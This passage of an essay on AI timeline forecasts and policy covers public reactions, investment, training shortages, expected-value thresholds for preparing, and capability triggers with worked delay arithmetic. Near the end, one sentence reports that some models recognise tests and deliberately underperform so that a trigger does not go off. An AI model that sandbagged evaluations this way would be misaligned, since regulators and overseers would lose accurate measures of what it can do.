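In experiments with 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People were more worried about the immediate harms to begin with. These results count against the common complaint that dramatic forecasts distract the public from present problems, at least in the minutes after people read one.

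Neither study followed people long enough to see whether they acted differently. On present evidence, forecasts of early dates seem to make the public a little more anxious without changing what it wants. The effect on a few executives or officials could be much larger, and a survey of the general public would not detect it.

### Data centres, training places and laws

The Times article describes companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips "in hopes of continuing the chart's upward trajectory". This may be part of the motive. But OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, and a company whose customers already want more than it can supply has enough reason to build without the chart.

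The best-documented case of a forecast directing investment is Gordon Moore's observation about the number of components on a chip, which became the baseline for the semiconductor industry's shared plans. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Each company invested enough to keep up because it expected its rivals to do the same. If AI companies now treat the time horizon trend this way, it will continue partly because they spent money to continue it, and its continuation will be weaker evidence that the original extrapolation was sound.

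Overestimating demand for AI leaves companies with idle capacity, and underestimating it leaves customers without enough. Suppose a company has one unit of capacity and one unit of demand, and it builds for demand that triples every year. If demand only doubles, after two years the company has 9 units of capacity for 4 units of demand, so 56% of its expensive chips are idle while they lose value. If it builds for doubling and demand triples, it has 4 units of capacity for 9 units of demand and must turn away 56% of the business. Shareholders and lenders bear most of the loss from overbuilding, while customers bear much of the loss from underbuilding through higher prices and delays.

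In training, the harm takes longer to appear and longer to undo. A new American doctor needs about five more years to qualify as a radiologist, so if hospitals had taken Hinton's advice in 2016, the shortage would have started around 2021. If a specialty that trains 100 people a year cut its intake to 50 for five years, it would end up 250 specialists short. Even if it then raised its intake to 150, it would need another ten years to make up the loss, because the first extra trainees would take five years to qualify. In fact, the number of radiology training places went up. Some students may still have avoided radiology because of the forecast, but nobody has counted them.

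A forecast that underestimates the pace of AI progress harms students who enrol in training for work that AI will soon do. Someone who spends three years and takes out a large loan to prepare for routine translation work, just as agencies stop paying for it, cannot recover the time or the money. Governments face the same risk on a larger scale when they pay for retraining. The Atlantic quoted Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School as saying that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labour force. The risk of preparing too little therefore looks greater now than the risk of preparing too much.

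If lawmakers expect slow progress and dangerous systems arrive early, the harm will be easy to see and the public will know whom to blame. The harm is harder to see when lawmakers act on a forecast of early arrival and the date passes uneventfully. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that favour large companies over start-ups, barriers to openly shared models, and research that nobody attempts. A mistaken forecast may also make it harder to pass a better law later, although this is a guess.

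### When a 5% chance is enough

Someone deciding whether to prepare for an event can compare the cost of preparing with the loss it would prevent. If C is the cost, L the loss avoided if the event happens, and p the probability of the event, preparing pays on average when:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If preparing costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20, it is worthwhile when the probability of the event is above 1/20, or 5%. A government could therefore be right to prepare for something it thinks will almost certainly not happen, just as people insure their houses.

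L is the loss that preparation would *prevent*, which is often much less than the total loss. If a safety programme would prevent only a quarter of a loss of 20, the threshold rises to 1 / (0.25 × 20) = 20%. Sarma and colleagues make a related point when they explain why officials have made little use of forecasts. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows very little about whether a particular policy would help.

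In April 2026 the Times reporter asked METR's researchers how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would begin that year. Their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. Everyone in that range thinks it probably won't happen, but under the rule, with a threshold of 5%, someone who says 10% should prepare immediately and someone who says 1% should not.

An example with three invented forecasters shows why the median is a poor guide here. Each forecaster gives a probability that dangerous systems will arrive by the end of 2028. Preparation again costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20.

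| | Median date | Chance by end of 2028 | Average loss avoided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2035 | 10% | 2.0 | Prepare now |
| Ben | 2035 | 2% | 0.4 | Wait |
| Carla | 2045 | 10% | 2.0 | Prepare now |

Ana should make the same decision as Carla, whose median differs from hers by ten years, but a different decision from Ben, whose median is the same as hers. If Ana's 10% is right and the government follows Ben, it doesn't prepare and loses 1.0 on average (2.0 − 1). If Ben is right and the government follows Ana, it prepares and loses 0.6 (1 − 0.4). An error that turns a 60% chance into 50% causes no loss, because the government should prepare in both cases.

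A newspaper that reports only a forecast's median leaves out the chance of an early arrival, which people need to know to decide when to prepare. Halstead's median for the Automated Coder was January 2029, but he gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027. Anyone who stood to lose 20 times what preparation would cost should have started preparing in August 2026, when he published the forecast.

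The rule is easy to abuse. If someone sets the loss at 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and nobody can tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.001% chance. Sarma and colleagues warn that such reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution. C also looks smaller than it is because costs such as abandoned research are hard to count. If the true cost is 3 instead of 1, the threshold is 15%, and even Ana should wait. The rule is most useful for cheap preparations that would help in many futures, such as hiring people who can test AI systems, and much less useful for choosing between drastic measures whose costs and benefits are both guesses.

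### Triggers instead of dates

Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by tying a measure to what AI systems can do. A law that requires outside testing from 2030 will be two years late if dangerous systems arrive in 2028, and five years early if they arrive in 2035. A law that requires testing once a system passes a stated capability threshold could be on time in both cases, and people who disagree about dates could still vote for it.

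Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make governments reconsider any plan based on long timelines: an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They think security measures should follow demonstrated abilities, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. They think help for workers can wait until job losses are observed, but only if the government has already built the programmes, which takes years of legislative work.

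A trigger still needs a forecast, because nobody can respond at once. Suppose a company uses a new system internally for three months before releasing it, testers take two months to measure it, and the government takes another twelve to put safeguards in place. The total delay is 17 months. To have safeguards ready in time, the government must set the trigger below the level it considers dangerous:

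trigger = dangerous level / 2^(delay / doubling time)

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* reports METR's suggestion that a time horizon of one month might be enough for an AI to do catastrophic harm to society, though its author doubts that horizons can predict this. Taking a working month as 167 hours:

Doubling every 7 months: 167 / 2^(17/7) = 31 hours

Doubling every 3.6 months: 167 / 2^(17/3.6) = 6.3 hours

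A government that relied on the older trend would set the trigger about five times too high for the newer one. Even the lower trigger would have come too late for a law written in 2026, since Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours by March.

Measurement adds its own errors. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data found that every horizon could be off by a systematic factor of 2.3. At the recent pace of progress, an error that large would set off a fixed trigger about four months early or late. Tests also become outdated quickly. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months she considered this much too low, and the test was almost saturated. The choice of test matters even more, because the horizons Naam took from companies' internal work were a small fraction of the benchmark ones. According to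 the Times article, some models can also recognise a test and deliberately underperform on it, which would keep a trigger from going off.

Abilities that involve judgment are the hardest to write into a law. METR's staff found none of the tests that AI models designed useful. But according to Newsroom America, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These results are hard to reconcile, and a law that depended on them would be challenged in court. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

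AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached near-top scores on tests whose designers expected them to stay difficult for years. People argued about what each result meant, and no single one changed policy much. Sarma and colleagues are therefore wary of automatic triggers. They recommend using such indicators to structure a continuing assessment, without committing to a response in advance. This approach could let officials explain away one result after another. A compromise would be a trigger that forces a public review by a fixed deadline but leaves the response open.

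Whoever writes the trigger must also decide how to treat an uncertain measurement. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours, roughly a working week. In March 2026, the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval that reached 66 hours. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was about an 8% chance that the true horizon had already passed 40 hours. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a regulator who waited for the central estimate to reach the threshold would have acted in September, about six months later. But if the review would prevent a loss 20 times its cost, an 8% chance is enough to justify it, so the regulator should have started it in March.
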